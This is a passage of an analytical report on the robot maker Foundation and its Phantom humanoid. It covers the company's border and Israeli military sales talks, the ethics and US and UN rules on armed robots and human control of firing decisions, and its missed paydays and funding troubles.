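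eWeek reported that a DHS spokesperson replied that the department had no pilots, active prime contracts or agreements short of a contract with Foundation. This doesn't rule out a subcontract, because a prime contract is one that a company holds directly with the government. Foundation gets some of its Pentagon work through a research institute, so a similar indirect arrangement with DHS is possible. The statement is also compatible with Pathak's account of a demonstration and early talks, though it doesn't confirm either.

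Some coverage made the department sound more interested than this. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) appeared two days after the Fox report, but its own summary says only that the government was reportedly meeting humanoid makers and that any contracts were "a ways off". In November, Wilkins dated Pathak's Fox interview to April, which made the talks look four months older than the August report supports.

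A walking robot would have to compete with equipment the border agencies already use, including camera towers, ground sensors and drones. On flat ground, a camera at a height of 1.7 m can see about 4.7 km to the horizon, while one on a 10-metre mast can see about 11 km. A Phantom would be more useful in a canyon or among boulders, where the terrain blocks a tower's view and vehicles can't go. It could walk to a sensor that had gone off and look around, but a drone could usually get there much sooner.

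Range would be another limit. If the MK2 walks at about 6 km an hour, like the MK1, it could walk 24 to 36 km over level ground on its four to six hours of battery life. If it had to walk back to its charger, it could patrol no more than 12 to 18 km away, and less on steep slopes or loose rock. Summer heat in the Arizona desert would make it even harder for the sealed robot to cool its motors.

Stationing one robot every 2 km along the whole border, which is about 3,100 km long, would require 1,550 on duty at any time. With one more robot charging for every two on patrol, DHS would need about 2,300. They would cost roughly $700 million at the $300,000 each that Foundation charges the US government. Pathak has not proposed anything on that scale. A $6 million trial of 20 robots in the most difficult terrain would be a more sensible start, but it would contribute almost nothing to the target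 of 50,000.

### What LeBlanc said about Israel

The Financial Times published LeBlanc's account of the Israeli talks in November. IsraelInfo, a Russian-language Israeli news site, relayed it on the evening of 11 November. Even Chen (2026) published a fuller summary the next day in *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels*.

LeBlanc said he had met senior officers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in September for preliminary talks. He also said he had toured tunnels in Gaza with a Phantom MK1, and that Foundation was in direct talks with the IDF's chief of staff, its highest-ranking officer. The two sides were considering having Foundation supply "up to 1,000" robots to scan tunnels, find tripwires and disable booby traps before soldiers went in. Foundation was also exploring combat missions for a later stage.

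The Financial Times called the talks preliminary, but the Telegraph reported that Israel was expected to buy up to 1,000 robots. The Financial Times account fits the public evidence better. The IDF referred the newspaper to Israel's Defense Ministry, which declined to comment. Even Chen found no official confirmation of the talks, no purchase order and no delivery date.

The ministry's silence is hard to interpret because defence ministries often refuse to discuss possible purchases. Israel's Defense Ministry handles major purchases for the army, so Foundation would need a contract with it even if the chief of staff liked the robot.

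LeBlanc is the only named source for the September visit, and his other claims are a reason for caution. He told the Financial Times that Foundation and a company it had acquired had received more than $70 million in contracts and funding from the US military, nearly three times the $24 million reported elsewhere. He may have been counting older or different funding.

### How a Phantom would cope in a tunnel

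Tunnels suit a humanoid better than open desert does because people built them to walk through. Some also have ladders and doors, which stop most wheeled vehicles. A Phantom would need to climb ladders to take full advantage of its shape, and Foundation has not publicly demonstrated this. A robot that finds a bomb in a tunnel may also save the soldier who would otherwise have found it.

An MK2 would fit tightly in many Gaza tunnels, which are about 2 m high and 1 m wide. At 1.83 m tall, it would have about 17 cm of headroom. If it fell, it could block the soldiers behind it, who would have to drag out the roughly 88 kg robot, possibly past explosives. The MK1 can't get up after a fall, and its lack of dust protection would be a particular problem underground.

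Tripwires are hard to detect with cameras. For a wire half a millimetre thick and two metres away to fill one pixel, a camera with a 90-degree view would need an image about 6,300 pixels wide. An ordinary 4K video camera's image is 3,840 pixels wide. Software can sometimes detect a line thinner than a pixel if it stands out clearly, but a dusty wire under a lamp may not stand out enough. The robot could use a lens with a narrower view or move closer, but either way it would have to walk slowly, because at the MK1's top speed it would cover the last two metres in a little over a second.

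Remote control is also harder underground. Soil and concrete absorb radio waves, and the signal weakens quickly around bends. An operator would need a cable, which can snag, or a chain of radio relays that the robot or soldiers leave along the way. Otherwise the robot would have to search the tunnel on its own.

It is unconfirmed whether the MK1 on LeBlanc's tour walked by itself, followed an operator's commands or did any searching. If it had no battery, like the robot the BBC saw in June, it must have run from a cable. Foundation could have learned a lot from the tour about headroom, dust and radio reception without proving that the robot could do the job.

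Disabling a trap takes more skill than finding one. The robot might have to hold a wire still, cut it or place a small charge beside it, and the MK1's hands are poor at delicate work. It could instead set off the trap, but then the army might lose a machine that the Telegraph priced at about $150,000. A small tracked robot or a drone could trigger many traps for much less. Israel would therefore need to compare how many metres of tunnel each kind of robot could clear, how many traps it missed and how often soldiers had to retrieve it.

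### The talks after LeBlanc's dismissal

Foundation dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, two weeks after the Financial Times report. His dismissal doesn't end the talks, because any contract would be with the company. But LeBlanc had handled nearly all of Foundation's sales, and his years in the Marines probably gave him credibility with officers. By his own account, he was also the one who met the Israelis and went into the tunnels.

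Foundation Future Industries named two new defence strategy advisers in a release on 7 December. Matt Westbrook served in the US government for 17 years, and Brian Hibbeln spent more than three decades in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Their experience should help Foundation in Washington. The release, including their biographies, does not mention Israel, so it is unclear who, if anyone, has taken over the talks.

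In the same release, Pathak said Foundation existed "to build the best heavy industrial robots in the world". The release listed mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as possible workplaces for the MK2. Foundation still describes the robot as built for both industry and defence, so this may only be a change of emphasis. Even so, the Israeli proposal may have lost its strongest supporter inside the company.

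### How close each came to a purchase

The table compares the three episodes as of early December 2026.

| | Las Vegas | US border | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Demonstration | Sales pitch | Preliminary talks |
| Main source | Unconfirmed | Pathak | LeBlanc |
| Government response | None known | DHS denied having any agreement, pilot or active prime contract | Defense Ministry declined to comment |
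| Number of robots | One | Not reported | Up to 1,000 |
| Known order | None | None | None |

The Israeli talks are the only ones with a reported quantity, 1,000 robots. That order would cost $150 million at the Telegraph's price and $300 million at the US government price. It would be very large for a company that expected to finish its first year of production with just over 40 robots, but only 2% of the 50,000 in the original plan.

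Delivery would also take time. The robot on the tunnel tour was an MK1, but Foundation plans to manufacture the MK2, which a careful buyer would want to test first. Foundation expects to make only a few hundred in its first batch, starting in early 2027. An order for 1,000 could therefore take up most of that year's output, even if the army asked for no changes.

A sale to Israel would probably need an American export licence too, if the US government treats the Phantom as military equipment. The government normally notifies Congress before licensing the largest arms sales, and this one might be large enough. Members of Congress who have criticized Eric Trump's stake in Foundation could then examine the deal.

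A paid pilot would be a more realistic first step than an order for 1,000 robots. Ten MK2s at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million, and a few months in training tunnels would show whether they were worth buying in quantity. Foundation has announced no such pilot with Israel or DHS. Its December release announced no new orders, although the company was trying to reassure investors and suppliers and would have had good reason to mention one.

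## Should humanoid robots carry weapons, and who decides to fire?

Foundation says a person will always control a Phantom's use of lethal force. US policy doesn't strictly require this, and no treaty does. An army that buys the robots may also want to change it. The case for sending machines into danger before soldiers is strong, but it supports unarmed robots better than armed ones.

### What Foundation has promised

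LeBlanc wants the Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can", according to the Time report that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. When Time visited Foundation in February 2026, the robot was holding real firearms and a replica M-16 rifle. Pathak told Koetsier that the Phantom would often be the first to enter a building and that enemies would stay hidden from a "docile" robot, so it had to be "first body in and deadly".

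Under Pathak's rule of "autonomous on how, but not on what", a person chooses the robot's targets. He took the same position in June 2026, saying that humans must always control decisions about lethal force, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026). Humanoid.Guide reported that he also said the robot's pilot program with the US military involved handling weapons but not firing them.

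Pathak didn't tell Koetsier whether a person would have to approve each target or could give a general order, such as to shoot anyone armed on the second floor. He also didn't say what an armed Phantom would do if it lost contact with its operator.

The promise would be hard to keep at the scale Pathak has in mind. He told Time that he expects swarms of thousands of Phantoms to eventually carry out complex operations. If 1,000 armed robots each proposed a target every ten minutes, and an operator took 30 seconds to judge each one, the swarm would keep 50 operators busy without a break. If operators took five seconds instead, nine could keep up, but they would have little time to notice a child at the edge of the picture.

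### Three ways of deciding to fire

Imagine that a Phantom with a rifle enters a room where an armed man is standing next to a civilian.

Under remote control, a soldier elsewhere watches the video, aims the rifle and fires. The robot's software only keeps it upright and moves its limbs. The soldier makes every judgment, but from slightly delayed video. If the video and the firing command take a combined 0.3 seconds to travel, a civilian walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 45 cm in that time, enough to step into the line of fire.

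With a human in the loop, the software finds both people, labels the man as armed, aims at him and waits for the soldier to approve or refuse the shot. Making that decision takes less skill and attention than steering a robot, so one soldier can supervise several. But soldiers may come to trust the label too much. If the software has mistaken a power drill for a pistol, a soldier with a blurred image and three seconds to decide may well approve the shot.

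An autonomous robot would enter with an order to shoot armed men, decide for itself that the man qualified, and fire. It would react fastest, but nobody would check its decision or notice that the man was putting down his gun. An army could let an operator watch and override the robot, which is called "human on the loop". Just Security matches this to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. In a small room, the encounter might be over before the operator could react.

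Foundation's promise rules out robots that select targets and fire by themselves, but permits remote control and firing with human approval. A robot that needs human approval is technically very close to a fully autonomous one, because if it can find a person, aim at them and wait for permission, it already has nearly everything it needs to shoot without permission. An army with access to the software might need only an update to remove the human decision.

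### What happens when the radio is jammed

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the robot uses, so the robot can't pick out its operator's signal. The jammer usually has the advantage of being closer to the robot. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the robot reaches it 100 times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter one kilometre away. If the robot is indoors, walls weaken the operator's signal further, and the jammer may be inside the same building.

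If the Phantom loses its radio link, it should stay on its feet because it balances using its onboard computers. How it uses its rifle depends on who was making the firing decisions before the link was lost.

| Who decides to fire | What the robot can do without a link | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers and fires | Stand still or follow a preset routine, such as walking back out | The armed man can destroy or capture it |
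| A person approves each target | Keep moving and watching, but not fire at anyone new; it might still fire at a man already approved | The man may surrender after the approval, and the operator can't cancel it |
| The machine selects and fires | Carry on as before | Nobody can stop it if it makes a mistake |

Engineers could reduce the danger of an outdated approval by making it expire. The robot could require a fresh signal every half-second while it prepared to fire, and hold fire if the signal stopped. But an enemy could then keep the robot from firing by jamming the signal.

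An army that kept losing robots this way would be strongly tempted to let them fire on their own. Time reported that Ukrainian drones with AI can already attack Russian soldiers without a human in the loop when jamming makes remote control impossible. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, called the move towards automation "a slippery slope".

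A fibre-optic cable between the robot and its operator would be immune to radio jamming. A few hundred metres of thin cable would be enough for one building, though it could snag on stairs or break in a doorway. To keep a person in charge, an army would need to buy reliable links along with the robots and accept that some missions would fail because a link failed.

### The moral case for risking machines first

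LeBlanc's "moral imperative" rests on the idea that losing a machine is better than losing a person, which is hard to dispute. But it also requires that the robot can do the soldier's job, that the fighting would happen anyway, and that the robot would be no more dangerous to civilians than the soldier.

The MK1 can't yet do the job. Its faults are a reason to delay arming humanoids but not to rule it out forever, because Foundation may fix them.

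The assumption that the fighting would happen anyway is more doubtful. Kavanagh told Time that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war". A government that expects to lose only machines may accept a riskier operation. Time gives the example of the US sending an unmanned submersible to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. This would feel less confrontational than sending a Navy ship, and China sinking the submersible would feel less confrontational than sinking a ship, but each step could still bring the US and China closer to war.

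A defender of armed robots can fairly reply that body armour and cruise missiles also make war less dangerous for the side that has them. Few people would ask soldiers to take extra risks just to make politicians hesitate. But humanoids could reduce the danger more than either. If they worked as well as Foundation hopes, they could take over searching houses and occupying towns, which still put large numbers of soldiers at risk. Fear of those casualties is one of the stronger restraints on starting a ground war.

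LeBlanc argues that robots would show more restraint around civilians than human soldiers do because robots don't feel fear or fatigue. Pathak adds that they would be more precise than air power. He told Koetsier that an army that wants to reach someone in a building without risking soldiers has to bring down the whole building. That is an exaggeration, since Time describes small drones that fly through windows to kill individuals.

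Whether a Phantom would save civilian lives depends on what it replaced. Even a clumsy robot would probably kill fewer people than bombing a block of flats. But if it replaced a trained squad, the robot and its operator would have to judge the people inside as well as the squad could.

The moral argument is weakest where it moves from sending a robot to arming it. An unarmed Phantom could also go in first, show soldiers who was in each room and take a bullet meant for one of them. Even if a gunman hid from it and waited for the soldiers, which Pathak is right to say might happen, they would enter knowing the layout and where someone could still be hiding. Armies could get most of the benefit this way without solving the problem of when a robot should shoot.

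### Telling fighters from civilians

Software that is usually right can still endanger many civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters in most inhabited buildings. Suppose a building holds two gunmen and 20 civilians, and the software classifies each person correctly 95% of the time. On average it will flag 1.9 gunmen and one civilian as targets, so about a third of the people it flags will be civilians. At 99% accuracy the share falls to about one in 11, which is still far too high for a machine that shoots everyone it flags.

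Spotting a weapon isn't enough either. The armed man might be a police officer, or he might be surrendering, in which case the law of war forbids shooting him. Time gives the example of a child holding open scissors who runs towards a robot, a threat any adult would recognize as minor. Enemies would also try to confuse the software. Humanoid.Guide reports that Robert Griffin, the humanoid researcher in Florida, told the BBC that human soldiers can defeat AI systems by behaving unusually.

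Human soldiers make terrible mistakes too. In his essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ramos (2026) acknowledges this but still argues for human judgment. The essay opens with his platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, which shows how tired the people making these decisions can be.

A robot's one real advantage here is that it could wait to shoot until someone fired at it. A soldier who hesitates may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot when they are unsure. Waiting could save civilians under any of the three arrangements, but only if commanders were willing to lose expensive machines and no soldiers were standing behind the robots.

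Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has a different objection. He told Time that machines "are not moral or legal agents" and will never understand the ethical implications of what they do. His objection would apply even if the robots became more accurate. Someone who disagrees could say that civilians would rather face a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person who understands those implications. But no public test of the Phantom comes close to showing that it would make fewer mistakes than a person in real buildings.

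Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that as humanlike machines become familiar, civilians could misjudge the danger of armed ones. Someone used to a humanoid carrying boxes at work might walk up to one carrying a weapon.

### Who is responsible for a wrong shot

If a soldier operating a Phantom by remote control shoots a civilian, responsibility is fairly clear, because the soldier aimed and fired. If a soldier approved a target that the software had mislabelled, investigators would have to ask how much time the soldier had and whether the commander knew the labels were unreliable. If the robot chose the target itself, responsibility is harder to assign, because the commander may not have foreseen the mistake and the programmer never saw the scene.

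Time describes this as a legal vacuum. Bonnie Docherty, who lectures at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, told the magazine that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits".

"Vacuum" is probably too strong a word for the gap in accountability. A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and a court could punish a commander who knowingly deployed an unreliable one. But the state might pay compensation without anyone going on trial, since serious war crimes usually require intent or recklessness. Having a person approve the decision to fire makes it easier to hold someone responsible, if that person had enough time and information to refuse. Otherwise the operator may take the blame for the software's error.

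### Deterrence through large numbers

Pathak told Koetsier that if the US military had 100,000 robots that demonstrably worked, it would "end a lot of wars before they start". That many robots would be twice the number Foundation plans to build and would cost $30 billion at the $300,000 per robot the company charges the US government. LeBlanc believes huge robot armies on both sides would cancel each other out, much as nuclear weapons do.

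The comparison with nuclear weapons is poor. A nuclear attack threatens losses that no prize is worth, and no country can be sure of stopping it. An enemy could stop robots by jamming them, blowing them up in a depot or waiting for their batteries to run down, and a country that lost 10,000 robots would lose only money and equipment.

LeBlanc's own prediction about robot warfare further weakens the deterrence argument. He expects battles between robots to become "an economic conflict", which he thinks is "all for the better". But the less people suffer in a war, the less reason they have to avoid one. If robots make war less deadly, as his moral argument assumes, they can't also deter governments by making it terrible.

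The argument is stronger when only one side has the robots. A country without them would have to send people to fight machines, and might well back down. But the country with the robots would also find it easier to attack. NextGenDefense reported that experts thought humanoid forces could make military action more likely. Pathak conceded that nuclear deterrence had left the great powers fighting proxy wars.

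### Whether rivals will build them anyway

Pathak says that China and Russia are pursuing humanoid soldiers and that Western companies should develop them too. He told Time that an arms race is "already happening". His claim that the two countries are pursuing humanoid soldiers is plausible. China leads the world in humanoid production, and NextGenDefense has described a Chinese combat robot that copies a soldier's movements, which is a form of remote control.

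But a rival's decision to build a weapon is a good reason to copy it only if the weapon works. Wheeled and tracked robots do most military jobs more cheaply than humanoids can. If China spent heavily on armed humanoids that fell over too often to be useful, the United States would benefit from letting China waste the money. A country could also prepare defences against armed humanoids, and continue research on unarmed ones, without putting armed ones into service itself.

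An American programme would also give China a reason to speed up. Pathak seems to welcome this. He told Time that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it forces everyone to innovate, and that he wants both China and America to have humanoid robots. That makes sense for someone who wants the technology to advance quickly, but it doesn't support his argument that America must arm humanoids to stay safe.

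His best reply would be that nobody can verify restraint. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a robot whether it waits for human approval before it fires. A government that kept its promise might therefore face an enemy that had secretly broken its own. This is a serious problem for any treaty on autonomy, but less so for a complete ban on arming humanoids, since a robot firing a rifle is easy to recognize in combat. A complete ban would be harder to negotiate, though.

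### Capture, hacking and use at home

An enemy who captures a Phantom gets its weapon and perhaps its software and recordings. Time notes that armies already collect sensitive information from captured drones. Hacking could be worse, because robots of the same model usually run the same software, so one flaw could let an enemy disable thousands of them or turn them against their owners.

Encryption, tamper-proof hardware and a command to erase a lost robot's memory would reduce these risks, although a jammer could block the command. Tanks and aircraft also depend on software that an enemy might attack, but their crews can often notice a problem and take over. A Phantom that had lost contact with its operator would have nobody on board to do so.

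Critics also fear that governments will use such robots against their own citizens. Time points to heavily armed immigration officers in US cities, National Guard deployments to six states in 2025 and the known biases of facial-recognition software. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and governments have sometimes fallen because soldiers did. Robots would remove that check if a few loyal operators could control many of them.

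Foundation pitched its robots to the Department of Homeland Security for border surveillance, and it is not known to have proposed arming them for that work. The fear that police or border agencies will use armed robots is therefore an issue for future law rather than grounds for accusing Foundation. The company could state clearly that it won't sell armed Phantoms to these agencies, and it would give up little by doing so now, before it has any such customers.

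### The companies that refused

In October 2022 six robot makers publicly pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They argued that arming widely available robots that can reach places where people live and work would create new risks and damage public trust. They also promised to check customers' plans where possible.

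The pledge lets its signers work with armies. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence, and they could still sell armies robots to carry supplies or inspect bombs. The pledge would have allowed the Phantom's supply trial in Ukraine, but not a Phantom with a rifle.

None of the pledge's six signers is known to have withdrawn, but it is unconfirmed whether all six still apply it. Since 2022, Rockwell Automation has bought one signer, Clearpath, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic has bought the commercial business of another, Open Robotics. The BBC reported in June 2026 that some makers of legged robots publicly opposed arming them. But the pledge has no outside enforcement and can't stop a buyer from attaching a gun to a robot after the sale.

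Figure, an American humanoid maker, refuses all defence work, according to Pathak. But Colby Adcock, who sits on its board and is the brother of its founder, runs Scout AI, which connects AI to military vehicles and drones. In a February 2026 test described by Time, Scout's software found and destroyed a target vehicle without further human intervention. Adcock thought humanoid soldiers were "probably a couple years out" from combat.

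These refusals show that humanoid makers can attract investors without selling weapons. But the refusals won't prevent armed humanoids, because one willing company can supply an army.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Time's report, as reprinted, says Pentagon protocols let automated systems engage only with human approval, which is stricter than the directive's wording.

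The difference is when a person uses judgment. Under the directive, a commander could in principle study a building, decide that only fighters were inside, and send in an approved autonomous robot for ten minutes. The commander would have used judgment over the use of force, even though nobody approved the individual shots. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the directive.

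Under the directive, an armed Phantom's classification would depend on its software. If a person selected the target and the robot only aimed and timed the shot, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon and wouldn't need special approval from senior officials. The operator could select one man or a specific group, but not a general class of targets. "The four men who just ran into that house" would probably count as a group, while "anyone with a rifle" would not.

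A Phantom that selected and shot people by itself would be an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development, and a similar panel would have to approve it again before the military put it into service. The directive exempts some autonomous systems that defend bases and vehicles, but only if they fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

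A robot that normally waited for approval but could switch to firing on its own would also need the reviews, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with an intended autonomous mode. This is a useful safeguard against the software update described above, but it depends on the armed service admitting that the mode exists.

The Department of Defense's rules on jamming have become less explicit. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets if they lost communications. The policy section of the 2023 version drops that sentence. It lists jamming among the causes of failure, and requires weapons to stop an engagement or seek operator input if they can't keep within their commander's intentions. A Phantom designed to choose new targets whenever it lost its link would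 still count as an autonomous weapon and need senior approval.

The directive probably doesn't cover Foundation's present work. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision did not cover early science and technology work, which includes field experiments. Foundation's known contracts are for research. The directive also applies only to the Defense Department, so it wouldn't govern an armed robot owned by the Department of Homeland Security.

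Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department had said little about which weapons it had reviewed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials didn't always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

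### Rules that may soon change

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, with a deadline of early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version has been confirmed, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can use to judge the Phantom.

Congress may set its own requirements. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected its targets, which would help investigators work out who was to blame for a mistaken shot. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version had become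 law when Liang wrote in the summer of 2026.

The Pentagon has also tried to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the department then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

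That dispute is relevant to Foundation's promise. If the policy covers the Phantom's control software, the Pentagon could insist on the right to use it in any way the law allows, including without human approval of each shot. Foundation could refuse and risk losing the contract, which would be hard for a small company that needs large customers. It could make its promise more credible by requiring human approval in its sales contracts and building that requirement into hardware that a software update can't change.

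### The UN talks

International rules won't be in place before Foundation's original deadline, the end of 2027. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries didn't commit to making it binding.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant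 achievement" but acknowledged that some would see the glass as half empty.

Countries can still reach agreement by consensus. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapons that most armies could do without. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapons, and the countries that lead in it would lose the most from a ban.

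The framework under discussion earlier in 2026 would have allowed most of what Foundation says it wants. Time reported that the framework would ban systems that are inherently unpredictable or that target people using biometric data, such as their faces. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on where and how long they could operate, and would need a stop switch that a person could use at any time. Remote control would easily meet these terms, and human approval probably would too.

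The stop switch would be the hardest requirement for an autonomous Phantom to meet, because a jammer could block the signal to stop. To comply, the robot would have to automatically stop shooting whenever it lost contact. That would be a sensible rule for every armed Phantom, and Foundation could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

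## Unpaid wages, a founder's lawsuit and the search for money

By early December 2026 Foundation couldn't reliably pay its staff. It had missed paydays in October and November and dismissed a co-founder, who then sued. It was relying on $150 million from a South Korean group that had not committed to invest. CNBC made much of this public after speaking to unnamed people close to the company. Other details come from court filings and from some of Pathak's emails to employees, which Reuters saw.

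### Pathak's earlier company, Synapse

Synapse's clients included the financial apps Mercury and Dave. The small banks behind the apps pooled many customers' money, and Synapse kept records of how much belonged to each person. The system was safe only while those records matched what the banks held.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 and cut off several of its partners about a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Readies Lawsuit Over Synapse Customer Fund Record-Keeping* (2025). Economy Media, citing CNBC, reports that more than 100,000 Americans lost access to about $265 million. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says the banks held $60 million to $90 million less than Synapse's records showed. The bankruptcy trustee put the gap as high as $96 million. If the records showed $265 million in total, between 23% and 36% of it was missing.

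Customers waited weeks or months while the banks compared their figures with Synapse's. Some reported losing "all or most of their life's savings", according to the regulator's complaint, which Mondaq quotes. Many said they could not afford food, rent or hospital bills.

Pathak blames one of the partner banks, Evolve Bank & Trust, and Evolve blames Synapse. At a creditors' hearing in June 2024, Pathak said Synapse may have mixed customers' money with its own and its partners' operating funds in accounts at Evolve, according to PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*. Mixing would make it very hard to tell whether the missing money was lost through bad bookkeeping or spent. A federal grand jury looked into possible crimes at Synapse. The report on that investigation did not name Pathak, and prosecutors have not charged him.

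The regulator sued Synapse on 21 August 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025). The settlement included a civil penalty of $1. Synapse was bankrupt, so a large fine would mostly have taken money from its creditors, but even a $1 penalty let the regulator compensate customers from a fund of penalties collected in other cases.

That November the CFPB set aside $46.2 million for Synapse's victims, between half and three-quarters of its own estimate of the shortfall. Economy Media puts the relief fund at $55 million, so the regulator may have added money later. The partner banks have paid out what they believe they owed, but it was not certain that every customer would be repaid in full, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*.

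### The first investors and the General Motors claim

Foundation was raising its first funding while Synapse's customers were waiting for their money. Todd Baker, a senior fellow at Columbia University's business and law schools, told American Banker that the AI frenzy seemed to have "addled the judgment" of Pathak's backers. But Tribe Capital, co-founder Arjun Sethi's own firm, had reportedly committed $10 million of the $11 million round.

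Foundation was seeking the last $1 million of a funding round when it claimed General Motors' backing, PYMNTS reported. GM denied this, and LeBlanc confirmed the denial. A large carmaker's endorsement would have given the round the independent support it lacked.

The size of the supposed $300 million order should have made investors suspicious. At the $100,000 a year per robot that Foundation later charged, that sum would have leased 3,000 robots for a year. At the time of the supposed order, Foundation was about two months old and had no robot. It is still unclear who wrote the claims.

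### What Foundation raised and what it asked for

Estimates of how much Foundation has raised differ by about $10 million. PitchBook, a database of private investments, counts $11 million from investors including Tribe, Defined and Gaingels, according to the Reuters report *S. Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), published in The Korea Times. Sacra's *Foundation* adds a second raise in the first quarter of 2025, for a total of about $21 million. PitchBook may have missed the second raise, since private companies don't have to announce every investment. Neither figure seems to include the bridge loan Foundation received in August 2026.

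Since at least January 2026, Pathak had been seeking hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $3 billion. The Next Web put the amount at $500 million, which would have bought about a seventh of the company if the valuation excluded the new money. Wilkins called Foundation "a $3.4 billion robot weapons company", but no investor is known to have invested at close to that valuation.

At a $3 billion valuation, investors would have been paying almost entirely for future growth. If Foundation had leased out all of the roughly 40 robots it expected to finish in 2025 at the full fee, they would have brought in $4 million a year, and the valuation was 750 times that. The price would have looked reasonable if 10,000 robots brought in the $1 billion a year that Pathak expected, so the valuation depended on investors believing the production targets.

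Prospective investors also worried about how Pathak ran the company, according to CNBC. He held most of the shares and was the only board member, so nobody inside Foundation could overrule him. On 7 December Foundation announced two new directors, which partly addresses that concern. But a majority shareholder can normally remove directors, so new investors would probably want a guaranteed board seat or a veto over large payments.

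### From late wages to missed paydays

The money Foundation had raised would not have lasted long. If it employed 100 people at an average cost of $200,000 a year, including benefits, its staff would cost $20 million a year, about as much as the company had raised in total by early 2025. Income from research contracts and leases would have helped, but Foundation also had to pay for parts, rent and the development of a new robot.

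Signs of slow payment appeared well before the first payroll problem became known. Foundation dismissed its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options were due to vest. In July 2026 he asked a San Francisco court to send a dispute over $100,000 in unpaid severance and expenses to arbitration, according to Focal News. In a February text message included in the court documents, Foundation's head of people apologized to him for the delay and said the payment was waiting for Pathak's approval. Foundation may have been short of cash by then, or Pathak may have been slow to approve the payment.

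Foundation paid its August 2026 wages about two days late, and could do so only because an existing investor provided a bridge loan, according to EconoTimes' *Foundation Employees Had Not Received Wages as of Nov. 14* (2026). A bridge loan is a short-term loan meant to last until a larger investment arrives, and Foundation still hadn't closed its larger funding round.

Foundation paid its employees on 15 October but not on 30 October. On 8 November Pathak told them by email that he saw the problem as "a timing issue, not an existential one for the company". People inside Foundation told CNBC they feared it could collapse without new funding. Both views could be right, because a delay in funding would cause the company to fail if the staff left before the money arrived.

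According to *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026), Foundation told employees on Friday 20 November that their health cover had ended retroactively to October. It offered them cover for November under COBRA, a federal scheme that lets people stay on a former group plan by paying the premiums themselves. Foundation promised to reimburse the premiums and said it was setting up a new provider. Until then, unpaid workers would have to pay for their own insurance.

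Foundation blamed Rippling, the company that administered its benefits. Rippling did not discuss Foundation's account directly, but told CNBC that it warns and then drops clients that can't meet payroll and benefit obligations for several months. This suggests Foundation lost its benefits coverage because it had stopped paying.

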